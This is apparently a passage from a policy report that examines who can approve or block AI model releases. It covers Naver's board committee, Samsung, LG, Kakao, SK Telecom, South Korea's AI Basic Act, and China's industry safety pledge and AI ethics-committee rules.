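The directors choose the committee's members and chair from among themselves, taking expertise into account. The regulations don't reserve seats for independent directors, and they leave the committee's meeting schedule to separate guidelines. The full board holds an ordinary meeting every two months. It can also meet at three days' notice, or sooner in an emergency, so it could act before most launches if someone alerted it to a problem.

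The board can overrule the committee. The committee must notify every director of its decisions, and any director who objects can require the chair to call a board meeting, where the board can decide again. This is useful if the committee has been too lenient, but the board could also reverse a committee decision to stop a launch. In 2023, the board included three insiders, while the committee had none.

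Neither framework describes a model or service that the committee has considered. Outsiders couldn't easily find out from the minutes, because a shareholder must request them in writing and the board then reviews the request. If the board decides it cannot disclose a matter, the refusal goes out in the chief executive's name.

### The filter problem

The 2024 framework explicitly gave the working group the task of choosing which issues went to the directors, who can only decide on issues that reach them. Version 2.0 lists the group beside the Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer but doesn't describe its task. The group probably still selects the issues, but the new text doesn't make clear who is responsible for the selection.

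Some filtering is unavoidable because Naver runs many AI services, and seven directors who meet every two months cannot study every test. If managers sent them everything, the directors would probably overlook the few results that mattered. A good working group would remove the trivial cases and explain the serious ones in terms a former banker or law professor could understand.

Serious problems can be lost at each stage before they reach the board. If service teams reported 80% of them to the AI Safety Center, the centre passed on 80% of those, and the working group sent up 80% of what it received, the directors would hear of only about 51%, even if everyone acted in good faith. The directors couldn't detect this from their agenda, since an agenda without any AI safety cases might mean either that the services were safe or that serious problems hadn't been passed on.

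The people who filter cases for the board might not always act in good faith either. They work for managers who want products to launch, and in most companies it is unfriendly to send a colleague's project to the directors. They can avoid referring a project without lying, by calling a danger "notable" instead of "high" or by agreeing on a minor safeguard and treating the matter as closed. Managers may also influence the timetable, because the board regulations allow a company executive to serve as a committee's secretary, who plans its meetings and drafts its guidelines for the board's approval.

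The directors have ways around the filter. Any director can request a board meeting on a particular subject, and can call it themselves if the chair refuses without good reason. The outside directors can also hire experts at the company's expense. But a director needs a reason to start asking questions, and neither framework gives the AI Safety Center or a worried engineer a direct way to reach a director.

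Other developers have partly solved this by making some reports automatic. Anthropic's directors receive each Risk Report and the internal feedback on it, whether or not managers think there is a problem. Naver could require the AI Safety Center to send the committee every pre-launch impact assessment of a high-risk service, along with a list of the concerns that the working group decided not to raise. The directors could then check a few of those decisions. Neither of Naver's frameworks contains such a rule.

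## Samsung, LG, Kakao and SK Telecom: safety committees under Korean law

Naver says publicly that its directors make the final decisions on AI safety. Samsung Electronics, LG, Kakao and SK Telecom all have people who review the risks of their AI, but none has published a rule that lets a safety body stop the launch of a general-purpose model. Some may well have such a rule internally. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, doesn't require one, and its duties for the most powerful models probably don't apply to any Korean model yet.

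| Company | Who reviews AI risk | Who leads the review | Who is above them | Published power to stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | AI Governance Council, drawn from several departments | Undisclosed | AI Strategy Committee, which the chief executive chairs | None |
| LG AI Research | AI Ethics Committee of internal executives | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | "Final decision-making" on ethics, with no rule on releases |
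| Kakao | AI & Technology Ethics Subcommittee and a separate AI safety unit | Kim Se-woong chairs the subcommittee | For the safety unit, a risk committee and an unnamed top body | None |
| SK Telecom | AI governance staff and a red team | Head of the General Counsel Center | Chief executive and a committee of directors | A decision before deployment, by an unnamed decider |

Most of these bodies began as ethics committees, which check whether a company follows principles such as fairness and transparency. Such a committee can be useful without approving products. SK Telecom and LG Uplus, LG's telecoms company, come closer to release approval because both describe a step at which someone decides whether an AI service may go ahead.

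### Samsung: a framework without thresholds

Samsung is the only one of the four that signed the Seoul commitments. Its five-page *AI Safety Framework* covers AI that runs on consumer devices. It contains no capability thresholds and no promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, although the Seoul signatories promised both. Samsung could reasonably argue that a model small enough for a phone is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but that leaves open what it would do with a larger model.

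Samsung's *AI Ethics* web page, updated in June 2026, lists the framework under a separate promise, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, and doesn't mention the Seoul commitments. LG AI Research, Kakao and SK Telecom also joined this pledge, which companies announced on 22 May 2024, according to Asia Economy's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*. The pledge includes promises to work with AI safety institutes and to help people identify AI-generated content. The text in "The World and Japan" Database (2024) also "recognizes" the Seoul commitments and promises responsible development in line with them. This connects LG, Kakao and SK Telecom loosely to the commitments, but it is much weaker than promising to set their own thresholds.

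Samsung's evaluators test each model on public benchmarks for problems such as toxicity and bias, and a red team attacks it in an isolated environment. The testers send interim reports to the developers, partly to "address any misalignments in the testing goals and results". This lets developers correct real mistakes, but also dispute an awkward finding before it becomes final. After the final report, the development team chooses the remedy it thinks most appropriate, such as retraining the model or deploying a safer one. The evaluators then plan another assessment. Samsung doesn't explain what happens if the model fails again, or who decides that it has passed.

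The AI Strategy Team runs the framework and sits on the AI Governance Council, alongside Samsung Research, the Compliance Team and other departments. The council supports, trains and oversees developers. It takes important issues to the AI Strategy Committee, so the chief executive would probably settle a serious dispute. But Samsung doesn't define which issues are important or require a launch to wait for the committee's discussion.

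Samsung's board has no AI committee. Samsung's *Board Committees* lists six committees, of which the Sustainability Committee seems the most likely to consider AI safety. When one of the six approves something, every director is told immediately and can call a full board meeting. The AI Strategy Committee is not one of the six, so its decisions apparently don't trigger this check.

### LG: final decisions on ethics, and open weights

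LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory, builds the EXAONE models and publishes the weights of many of them. Users had downloaded them more than 8.8 million times by December 2025. Because nobody can recall published weights, the decision to publish is LG's most important safety decision, and the laboratory has not said clearly who makes it.

The AI Ethics Committee is the body most likely to decide on model releases at LG AI Research. The *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (LG AI Research, 2026) describes it as the laboratory's highest decision-making body on AI ethics, with the final decision on ethical issues. It is a management committee of internal executives, whom LG AI Research doesn't name. "Ethical issues" could include whether to publish a dangerous model, but the committee's stated task is to set strategic direction, which seems less connected to individual launches.

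Knowing who chairs the committee would help outsiders judge its independence. According to the UN Global Compact's speaker profile *Youchul Kim*, the laboratory's head of strategy oversees AI ethics governance as well as its research portfolio and partnerships. He may or may not chair the committee. Like Andrew Jackson at G42, he has other duties that give him reasons to want a flagship release to go ahead.

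Two other bodies at LG AI Research do the daily work. The AI Ethics Office coordinates policy. In the AI Safety Task Force, which the laboratory launched in 2025, ethics specialists, model researchers and product planners work together to improve the models' safeguards. The task force has no vote on releases.

The laboratory's most concrete procedure is the AI Ethical Impact Assessment, which is mandatory for all its research projects, according to Asia Economy's *LG Presents AI Technology Enhancing Data Reliability at 'Paris AI Summit'*. A project team describes its work, identifies risks, chooses remedies and gives each remedy a priority, a deadline and a person responsible. At the end of the project, someone checks whether the team has put the remedies in place. In 2025, the laboratory assessed about 60 projects and found 219 potential risks.

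Teams at LG AI Research implemented 82% of the planned remedies, a figure few companies disclose about their own safety work. The laboratory attributes the shortfall mainly to postponed projects and to work that teams moved into later phases. Some remedies were still missing, so a missing remedy doesn't automatically prevent a project from finishing, and no published rule requires even top-priority remedies to be in place before release. The assessments also concentrate on other kinds of harm, with about 60% of the risks concerning data, such as unrepresentative samples and copyright.

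LG AI Research has a separate list of 226 risk categories for dangerous answers, ranging from privacy violations to loss of control over AI. Its testers use 2,260 items based on this list. K-EXAONE, a model the laboratory unveiled in January 2026, scored 96.1%, compared with 92.5% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The laboratory calls this "independent validation", though it wrote the list, built the test and trained the model. It doesn't publish a pass mark, so no one can judge from the score alone whether K-EXAONE was safe enough to release.

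The test also measures how the model responds with its safeguards in place. An assessor deciding whether to publish the weights would need to know what the model could do after users removed those safeguards.

LG Uplus has the clearest approval procedure in the group. Its staff rate a service's risk as high, medium or low, assess its benefits and its effects on people, go through a 40-item checklist and attack the system to find weaknesses. LG Uplus doesn't specify who then reviews the results, can ask for improvements, and approves the service as suitable for deployment. It gives an AI Ethics Committee the final decision on AI ethics, but in February 2026 that committee was still "scheduled to operate".

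LG Electronics has an AI Committee for executive oversight and has built safety checklists into its compulsory development process. It doesn't disclose whether a failed checklist stops a product. Ethics officers from the main LG companies meet every quarter, but the group's role is to advise and share information.

### Kakao: three levels and several ethics bodies

Kakao, which runs South Korea's dominant messaging app, introduced its AI Safety Initiative in October 2024. According to Asia Economy's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification*, three levels of the company review AI risks: a unit called AI Safety, a committee for company-wide risks, and "the highest decision-making body", which the article doesn't name. Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework* says these levels check whether the company's risk evaluations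 and countermeasures are appropriate. It doesn't say whether all three must approve a launch.

The top body could be the chief executive, the full board or the board's ESG Committee, which handles environmental, social and governance matters. Kakao calls the ESG Committee its highest decision-making body for sustainability and gives it the power to approve "material issues and non-financial risks", which could reasonably include a dangerous model. But Kakao has not publicly assigned decisions on AI releases to the committee.

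Kakao's staff also use a seven-item checklist, which includes bias and transparency, at four stages from planning a service to monitoring it after launch. The company's Technology Ethics Subcommittee, formed in April 2024, is supposed to find risks early across the group. It now appears to operate as the AI & Technology Ethics Subcommittee under Kim Se-woong. Kakao has not published a rule that an unsatisfactory checklist answer blocks a launch, or that the subcommittee can block one.

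*Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics* (Lee, 2026) reports that the subcommittee gained a panel of seven outside experts in July 2026. They come from fields including law, philosophy and children's rights, and one of them, Kim Myung-joo, directs the Korean AI Safety Institute. Kakao promised to publish the panel's activities and reflect its recommendations in internal policies. The panel can therefore influence the rules for future products, but Kakao gave it no say over particular launches.

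Kakao's Compliance and Trust Committee, another outside body, may have more power. Kakao set it up in 2023 to oversee legal compliance and ethics across the group. Asia Economy's *Kakao Compliance Committee Composed of 7 Members* reported that the committee would have strong authority, including the power to demand urgent suspensions, but the report is unclear about what it could suspend. *Kakao Compliance Committee Accelerates Efforts to Enhance Compliance Management* (Kim, 2026) reported that AI governance was a main subject when the committee met about 30 representatives of Kakao companies in June 2026.

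If the power to suspend still exists and covers products, this committee could be a stronger check on a launch than Kakao's specialised AI bodies. Its members are outsiders, so they have less reason to fear for their careers. However, their main concern is whether Kakao obeys the law, and a company could legally release a model with dangerous abilities.

### SK Telecom: a decision before deployment

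SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, has described its structure in more detail than Samsung or Kakao. In its annual report for 2024, SK Telecom (2025) listed five steps for an AI product: planning, identifying risks and opportunities, self-assessment, "review and decision-making", and deployment. This implies that someone can reject a product before launch, but the company doesn't name that person or body or say what result would lead to a rejection.

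According to the same report, the board makes final decisions on critical AI governance matters, such as investments and business plans, while its ESG Committee evaluates the risks of AI services and discusses responses. Elsewhere SK Telecom calls the ESG Committee the highest decision-making body. Neither description requires directors to approve a particular model, and the examples of investments and business plans suggest that they mostly consider strategy. As at Naver, they would depend on managers to bring them difficult cases.

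The 2024 structure put the red team in the department that protects customer information, which answers to the chief information security officer. This is sensible because the testers don't work for the managers who sell AI services. The red team and the AI governance staff reported regularly to executives. The chief governance officer, who also ran external relations, reviewed the main issues with the chief executive.

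SK Telecom has since moved AI governance under the head of its General Counsel Center, who answers to the chief executive, according to its latest sustainability report. Its ESG Committee consists of three independent directors. A chief lawyer is probably better placed to object to a launch than a head of product. But lawyers are most confident about legal risks, and may hesitate to delay a model that breaks no rule.

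Commercial pressure may be pushing companies toward lighter internal review. Asia Economy reported that SK Telecom planned to simplify reporting and approval procedures when it gathered its AI businesses into an in-house company in autumn 2025. This may only have removed paperwork, but if it removed a safety review, outsiders could not easily tell.

SK Telecom gives its internal auditors some independence from the chief executive, but it has published no similar protection for the people who judge whether its AI is safe. The auditors work under the board's Audit Committee, which must consent before the company appoints or dismisses their head, so the chief executive can't act alone to remove a head of audit who asks unwelcome questions.

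SK Telecom's competitor KT created the post of Chief Responsible AI Officer in 2024. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, describes the officer as having operational authority as well as an advisory role. It is easier to know whom to blame for a bad decision when one named executive has this authority than when overlapping committees share it.

### What the AI Basic Act requires inside a company

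The AI Basic Act has three main sets of duties, covering high-performance AI, high-impact AI and the labelling of generative AI. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials regarded the safety duties for the most powerful systems as a world first, although the EU's duties on advanced models had started to apply in August 2025.

A system counts as high-performance if its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The law firm Cooley's briefing *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says that companies with such systems may have to maintain a risk management plan and user protection measures throughout the system's life, and report on how they carry out both. Training compute may not be the only test, because Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* noted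 that the draft rules also covered systems that qualified as frontier or high-risk in other ways.

No Korean model is publicly known to have reached 10²⁶ operations, and a rough calculation shows how far away the largest ones probably are. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of text) it learns from. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters. Even if every parameter were active for every token, the model would need about 32 trillion tokens to reach the line:

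10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 519 billion) ≈ 32 trillion

K-EXAONE, with 236 billion parameters, would need about 71 trillion training tokens. Both models activate only a small share of their parameters for each token, so they would actually need several times more. For now, this part of the Act is more likely to apply to American companies that offer their models in South Korea than to the four Korean companies.

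The duties on high-impact AI matter more to Korean companies today. They apply to systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights in particular fields, such as recruitment and loan screening. A company must have a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, keep records and put people in charge of supervising the system. It must also try to assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can be both high-impact and high-performance, in which case both sets of duties apply.

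These rules can give a safety committee better evidence, but the company still chooses who decides. They also might not cover a general chatbot with dangerous abilities, because the Act defines high impact largely by the field in which people use a system.

Korean law imposes no general duty to create an AI committee or appoint an AI specialist to the board, according to *Corporate Governance 2026* (Park, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Large foreign providers without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, but the representative serves as a contact for the authorities and needs no power over releases. Directors have a general duty to supervise the company's risks, and they could be liable if they failed to set up adequate controls for AI. That gives them a reason to ask questions, though a court would normally consider whether they had met this duty only after something had gone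 wrong.

Financial companies face stricter rules. Their boards must approve standards for internal control and risk management, as well as a document that assigns responsibility for these tasks to particular executives. Kakao Bank may therefore have to specify who is responsible for a loan-scoring model more clearly than Kakao does for a chatbot with far more users.

Park and colleagues note that companies also have no general duty to describe their AI governance in annual reports. They must disclose AI risks that are material to investors, but the name of a committee's chair would rarely qualify. This helps explain the gaps in the table above, since Samsung and LG can leave out their chairs and decision rules without breaking any disclosure rule.

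The penalties are mild. Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* reports that there are no criminal penalties. The authorities first order a company to correct a breach, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300, which is less than SK Telecom's average revenue per minute in 2025. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, and may extend it. A company that takes the Act seriously in 2026 probably does so for its reputation or its relations with the government.

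### The ministry and the AI Safety Institute

The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the AI-specific duties and writes the detailed rules. Companies don't need its approval to launch a model. The ministry might use a corrective order to keep a service off the market until the company complied, but only if the company had breached the Act, for example by not having a risk plan. It has no publicly known power to block a release just because it thinks a model is too dangerous.

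The ministry also wants the industry to grow. When it drafted the rules in September 2025, it promised "minimum necessary regulation", according to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The OECD reports that the ministry is spending about 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 advanced processors, which it is distributing through Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao. Officials could make access to these processors depend on safety tests, which could give them more influence than a fine of 30 million won. But a ministry that has paid for Korean models may be reluctant to find fault with them.

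The Korean AI Safety Institute works mainly through research and cooperation. It has prepared a map of AI risks to guide government and industry, according to IST, an American security think tank that worked with the institute. LG Electronics signed a cooperation agreement with the institute in June 2025. In Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*, Kim Myung-joo described plans to work with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao to build a system for finding and managing hidden AI risks. He argued that even AI companies don't fully understand the dangers in their systems.

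Companies are probably more willing to show their test results to an institute that helps them than to one that can punish them. But the institute is not publicly known to have any power to stop a release, so a developer could launch despite its warning. Kim Myung-joo's seat on Kakao's panel lets him raise concerns directly with the company, but could also make it awkward for him to publicly criticise a policy he had helped write.

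## Chinese companies: appointed safety leads and ethics committees

Twenty-two Chinese companies have promised to put someone in charge of AI safety, and national rules require some developers to have an ethics committee. The promise does not mention any power for that person over releases. The ethics committee can refuse a project or halt one already running, which is more than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can do and more than the AI Basic Act requires of Korean companies. But the committee judges research and development projects against broad ethical principles, and it may not see a dangerous test result before a launch.

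| Question | Safety leader under the industry pledge | Ethics committee under national rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses? | A specialised team in the company | The project's leader, then the committee |
| Who decides? | Not specified | The committee, by a two-thirds vote |
| Who can overrule? | Not specified | Outside experts can object to an approval, for listed projects only |
| Who appoints? | The company | Not specified |
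| Who outside learns of it? | The public, as far as the company discloses | A state registration platform |
| What if they disagree? | Not specified | The applicant can appeal to the same committee |

### The alliance and its signatories

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close government ties, launched its safety commitments on 24 December 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, describes the alliance as guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under that ministry, drafted the commitments. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general.

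The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists the first 17 companies to sign. The large technology companies were Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business. The newer model developers were DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, and the older AI companies were SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm. The others were Ant Group, the security company 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, was not on the list.

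ByteDance's position is less clear than the others' because its subsidiary Volcano Engine signed, rather than ByteDance itself. The promise may therefore not cover other ByteDance teams that build or release models.

The commitments are voluntary, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that nobody can enforce them. But according to Singer, the alliance's working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that ignores the safety pledge may therefore be unprepared for a regulation with similar wording.

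### Commitment I and the powers it leaves out

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) published a revised version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. CnAISDA is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, including CAICT, and presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It has no staff or budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), and CAICT leads the work on the commitments.

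In the first of the seven commitments, a company promises to set up a specialised team for risk assessment and safety governance and to "designate a leader responsible for AI security and safety". It also promises to set its own risk baselines, take suitable precautions when it open-sources a model, and manage risks from development through to deployment, with clear procedures for identifying and responding to them.

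This is more concrete than the Seoul commitments, whose signatories promised only to assign roles and responsibilities. A Chinese signatory should be able to name its safety leader, although it hasn't promised to publish the name.

The leader's job is not clear from the title, because the Chinese text uses a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A company could probably comply by giving the role to its head of cybersecurity, who would be well qualified to stop someone stealing a model but might have little experience judging whether it could help a novice make a toxin.

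The baselines are also weaker than capability thresholds. They must be "realistic" in the English version, which the Chinese version words as fitting the company's actual needs. Each company decides what that means, and Commitment I includes no promise to stop if a model falls short of the baseline. Commitment II requires expert testers to attack a model before its release or update, but states no consequence for bad results. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have promised more than the other signatories because they also signed the Seoul commitments, which call for thresholds. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive in China when the government wanted to show it was embracing AI.

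Commitment I doesn't give the safety leader a veto or specify whom the leader reports to. It also doesn't specify what happens if the leader objects to a launch that the head of product wants. A company would meet the commitment whether it gave its leader a direct line to the board of directors and the right to stop any release, or put the leader three levels below the person whose product is under review.

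CAICT writes in its research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), that AI safety in large companies usually belongs to a particular business department. Managing AI risk also involves the IT, research, legal and compliance departments, and CAICT concludes that a small department has trouble getting a large corporate group to act. It doesn't give figures or name the companies, but it runs the pledge and has good access to the signatories, so its description deserves some weight. If it is right, the typical Chinese safety leader can probably fix problems within one department but would struggle to hold back a flagship model.

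The July 2025 revision left the first five commitments unchanged, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). In the sixth, companies now commit to preventing misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", which the text does not define. The seventh concerns international cooperation. At the same event, Yu warned that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these dangers appears in the text, so a safety leader could not cite a specific commitment about them.

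### What the companies disclosed

CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledge, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks and encouraged them to share their own methods of evaluating risk.

In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices, according to CAICT. The subjects included safety team structure, risk baselines, red-teaming and emergency response. By then, the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin had also joined the pledge, bringing the total to 22 signatories. At least four signatories therefore apparently disclosed nothing.

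Outsiders can learn little from the disclosures about who decides. Concordia AI found them "relatively generic" and without detailed insight into individual companies. If each practice came from a single company, companies reported an average of 2.4 practices across the six commitments of the original pledge, so many would have reported nothing on at least half of the commitments.

No one has publicly confirmed that the companies do what they disclosed. CAICT lists testing and cooperation with third parties as future ways to verify the disclosures. CAICT also thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for supporting its report, so the report is well informed about these companies but not independent of them.

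CAICT cites Alibaba as an example of how a company can set basic limits. Alibaba has identified compliance points for personal information, content safety, model safety and intellectual property. For frontier risks and how much of them a company should accept, CAICT cites OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. CAICT would presumably have preferred a Chinese example if one of the signatories had offered a good one.

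### DeepSeek and the second text

AI Frontiers described DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments in July 2025. DeepSeek had signed the first version, and its open models are popular around the world. If it backed out after seven months, that would be a bad sign for the whole pledge.

The opposing argument is that there was no second round. On this view, the July text set out follow-up work, and companies had not yet had an opportunity to sign it. The published document supports this reading, since CnAISDA's members launched it in their own name and it lists no companies.

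The count of signatories also suggests that DeepSeek did not withdraw. Concordia AI reported that five companies had joined "the original group of 17", which included DeepSeek, and CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026. DeepSeek's absence is very weak evidence that it was unenthusiastic about the new text. It would be more useful to know whether DeepSeek was one of the 18 companies that disclosed their practices, but CAICT's report gives only the total.

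### Safety bodies at eight developers

Besides the pledge, the Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies provides information on their safety staff. *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) shows that Zhipu, OpenAI and xAI answered the survey in July 2025, while DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. DeepSeek's lack of response was therefore not unusual, even among companies that publish much more about safety.

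| Developer | Signed the pledge | What CAICT's report or the survey adds |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | December 2024 | Has a body for AI safety governance, which CAICT doesn't name |
| Tencent | December 2024 | Also has an unnamed governance body; its Zhuque Lab builds tools that find security flaws in AI systems |
| Baidu | December 2024 | No safety body or leader |
| ByteDance | December 2024, through Volcano Engine | No safety body or leader |
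| DeepSeek | December 2024 | No safety body or leader |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | December 2024 | Has an incident commander, but declined to describe its safety teams |
| MiniMax | December 2024 | No safety body or leader |
| Moonshot | Not among the first 17 or the five that followed | No safety body or leader |

Neither source names a responsible officer at any of the eight companies. The posts may still be filled, and a company may well name its safety leader in an annual report or stock-exchange filing. But a name alone would not be enough to judge how much authority that person has.

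A safety body's title is a poor guide to its power, as Tencent's Zhuque Lab shows. Its AI Infra Guard tool checks the software a model runs on for known weaknesses. This is valuable and may well delay a product until engineers fix a flaw, but it is different from deciding whether the model itself is too dangerous to release.

### Z.ai's answers to the survey

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, revealed more in its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey than Chinese developers usually do, but it said the names, tasks and size of its technical safety teams were confidential. xAI, by comparison, reported one team of three people and another of one.

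Zhipu said it has a formal written policy of promptly notifying an authority if safety testing shows that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk, even if it never releases the model. OpenAI and xAI answered that they had no such policy. If Zhipu follows this policy, the authority would learn of a serious finding before a chief executive could suppress it. But the policy covers only regulators, so the public might not hear of the finding. It also takes effect only after someone has decided that the model exceeds the threshold, and Zhipu didn't say who makes that decision.

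Zhipu also described a written emergency response plan for after release, with a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, and contacts in government agencies for particular dangers. It said it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this within the past year, but it did not tick the option for a full live drill. The incident commander is the clearest example of a responsible officer in these sources at any of the eight developers, but the role begins only after something has gone wrong. A rollback also doesn't affect weights that have already been published.

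Zhipu reported that before release it trains models to perform dangerous tasks, to see what a determined user could get out of them. It listed biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion and politics. OpenAI and xAI said they did no testing of this kind. OpenAI explained that it tests versions of its models that don't refuse requests, which it considers appropriate because it keeps the weights private. Zhipu's method is better for a company that publishes weights, because users can retrain a published model in the same way. But Zhipu gave no results and no threshold that a model must not exceed.

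All of these answers come from Zhipu, and its statement that it had published a safety framework and was still implementing it is hard to reconcile with other evidence. The Future of Life Institute repeated the statement in a later table. But METR's December 2025 count included no Chinese developer, and AI Frontiers wrote that none of the Chinese companies had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. Zhipu may have had a shorter document in mind that METR did not regard as a framework. The other answers may be accurate, but this discrepancy is a reason not to rely on them without seeing the policies.

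In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese framework of the year. It is a guideline for developers of general-purpose models, with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company could adopt it and avoid much of the work of writing its own framework, but it would still have to decide who applies the red lines to its models.

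### When a company needs an ethics committee

The rules on ethics committees come from two documents. The first, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), is a set of trial measures by the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies. It covers ethics review across science and technology, and took effect on 1 December 2023. The second, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), adapts the system to AI. It took effect on 20 March 2026, and the government announced it on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Where the AI measures have no rule, the 2023 measures apply.

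The AI measures cover research and development in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They probably require an ethics committee only at organisations whose AI research involves ethically sensitive fields. In the Chinese text, Article 9 requires a committee in line with Article 4 of the 2023 measures, which makes one compulsory only for those organisations. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes an English translation, concludes instead that every company developing AI must set up a committee.

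For the largest developers the difference hardly matters, since a chatbot with millions of users could easily affect public order. A smaller company with no committee, or an inadequate one, can pay an outside "service centre" to review its projects. The centres are supposed to spare small companies from finding their own ethicists and lawyers. However, a centre that depends on fees may hesitate to refuse a regular customer. The measures place the centres under government supervision but don't regulate how they earn money.

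### Seven members and a two-thirds vote

A committee must have at least seven members, including experts in AI technology, AI applications, ethics and law. It must include both men and women, and people from outside the organisation. Members serve renewable terms of up to five years. They must declare conflicts of interest and withdraw from cases that affect them. The company must provide staff, offices and money, and ensure the committee can work independently.

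These requirements are stronger than those G42 or LG AI Research has published for its own committee. But neither set of measures specifies who appoints or can dismiss members, so management probably does both. The rules also set no minimum number of outsiders, so a committee of six employees and one professor would seem to satisfy them.

At least five members must attend a meeting, and a decision needs the support of two-thirds of those present. Approval therefore takes four votes when five members attend and five votes when seven attend, so two members can block approval at the smaller meeting and three at the larger. Rejecting a project takes the same majority, so if five members split three to two, the committee can neither approve nor reject the project, and the project has no permission to start.

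### What the committee can refuse

The committee has 30 days from accepting an application, or longer in complicated cases, to approve the project, refuse it, or send it back for changes and another review. Geopolitechs translates the third option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese text is stricter and requires the committee to review the changed project before it can go ahead.

An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal to the committee itself, which must decide again within seven working days if it finds the arguments convincing. Neither set of measures gives the chief executive a right to reverse a refusal. Under the 2023 measures, starting a project without the required approval or obstructing a review can lead to penalties. On paper, the committee has a veto, with a rule for handling disagreement that most of the frameworks from the United States, the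 Gulf and South Korea lack.

The company is responsible for investigating its own breaches first. If the suspect is the head of the organisation, the authority above it investigates, or the provincial science department if there is no such authority. This rule is sensible, since few employees would want to investigate their own chief executive. But the provincial department would have to hear of the case, and the company's own staff would be most likely to know about it.

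After approving a project, the committee must normally review it again at least every 12 months, and can suspend or terminate it if necessary. The project's leader must report changes in the ethical risks as they arise.

### What the committee may never see

The committee reviews "science and technology activities", meaning research and development projects. No article requires a separate vote on releasing the finished model. Members see the plan, including the algorithms, data, testing methods and intended users. As at G42, the committee has its clearest power before training, when its members know least about the model.

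Suppose a company's testers find, two months before launch, that a new model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent. The finding should reach the ethics committee through the project's leader, who probably wants to launch. If the leader regards it as a technical defect rather than a change in ethical risk, the committee might first hear of it at the next annual review. Commitment I of the industry pledge doesn't require the safety leader to inform the committee, and the ethics measures don't mention the safety leader.

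The criteria give members wide discretion. They must consider whether a project benefits people, treats them fairly, remains controllable, is transparent, keeps adequate records and protects privacy. They must also judge whether its benefits justify its risks. A committee could refuse a dangerous model on these grounds, but the measures contain no capability thresholds and don't mention weapons. Members with a background in privacy law may be much more confident about refusing a project that misuses medical records than about refusing a dangerous model.

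The chair can assign two or more members to do a lighter review of a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, or of a small change to an approved plan if the change doesn't worsen the balance of risks and benefits. If these members disagree or have doubts, the case goes to a full meeting. A company might present a much more capable version of an existing model as a small change to avoid full review.

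A company must register its ethics committee's members, charter and rules on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up, and submit a report on the committee's work by 31 March each year. Committees are supposed to make their procedures public, but have no general duty to publish their decisions. Officials may therefore know whether and how often Alibaba's or DeepSeek's committee has refused a project, but the public doesn't.

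The AI-specific system is also new. In May 2026 the ministry started a pilot programme to explore how to implement it, beginning in provinces with national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

### When outside experts review the decision

Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts:

- Systems that closely combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.
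- Models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness.
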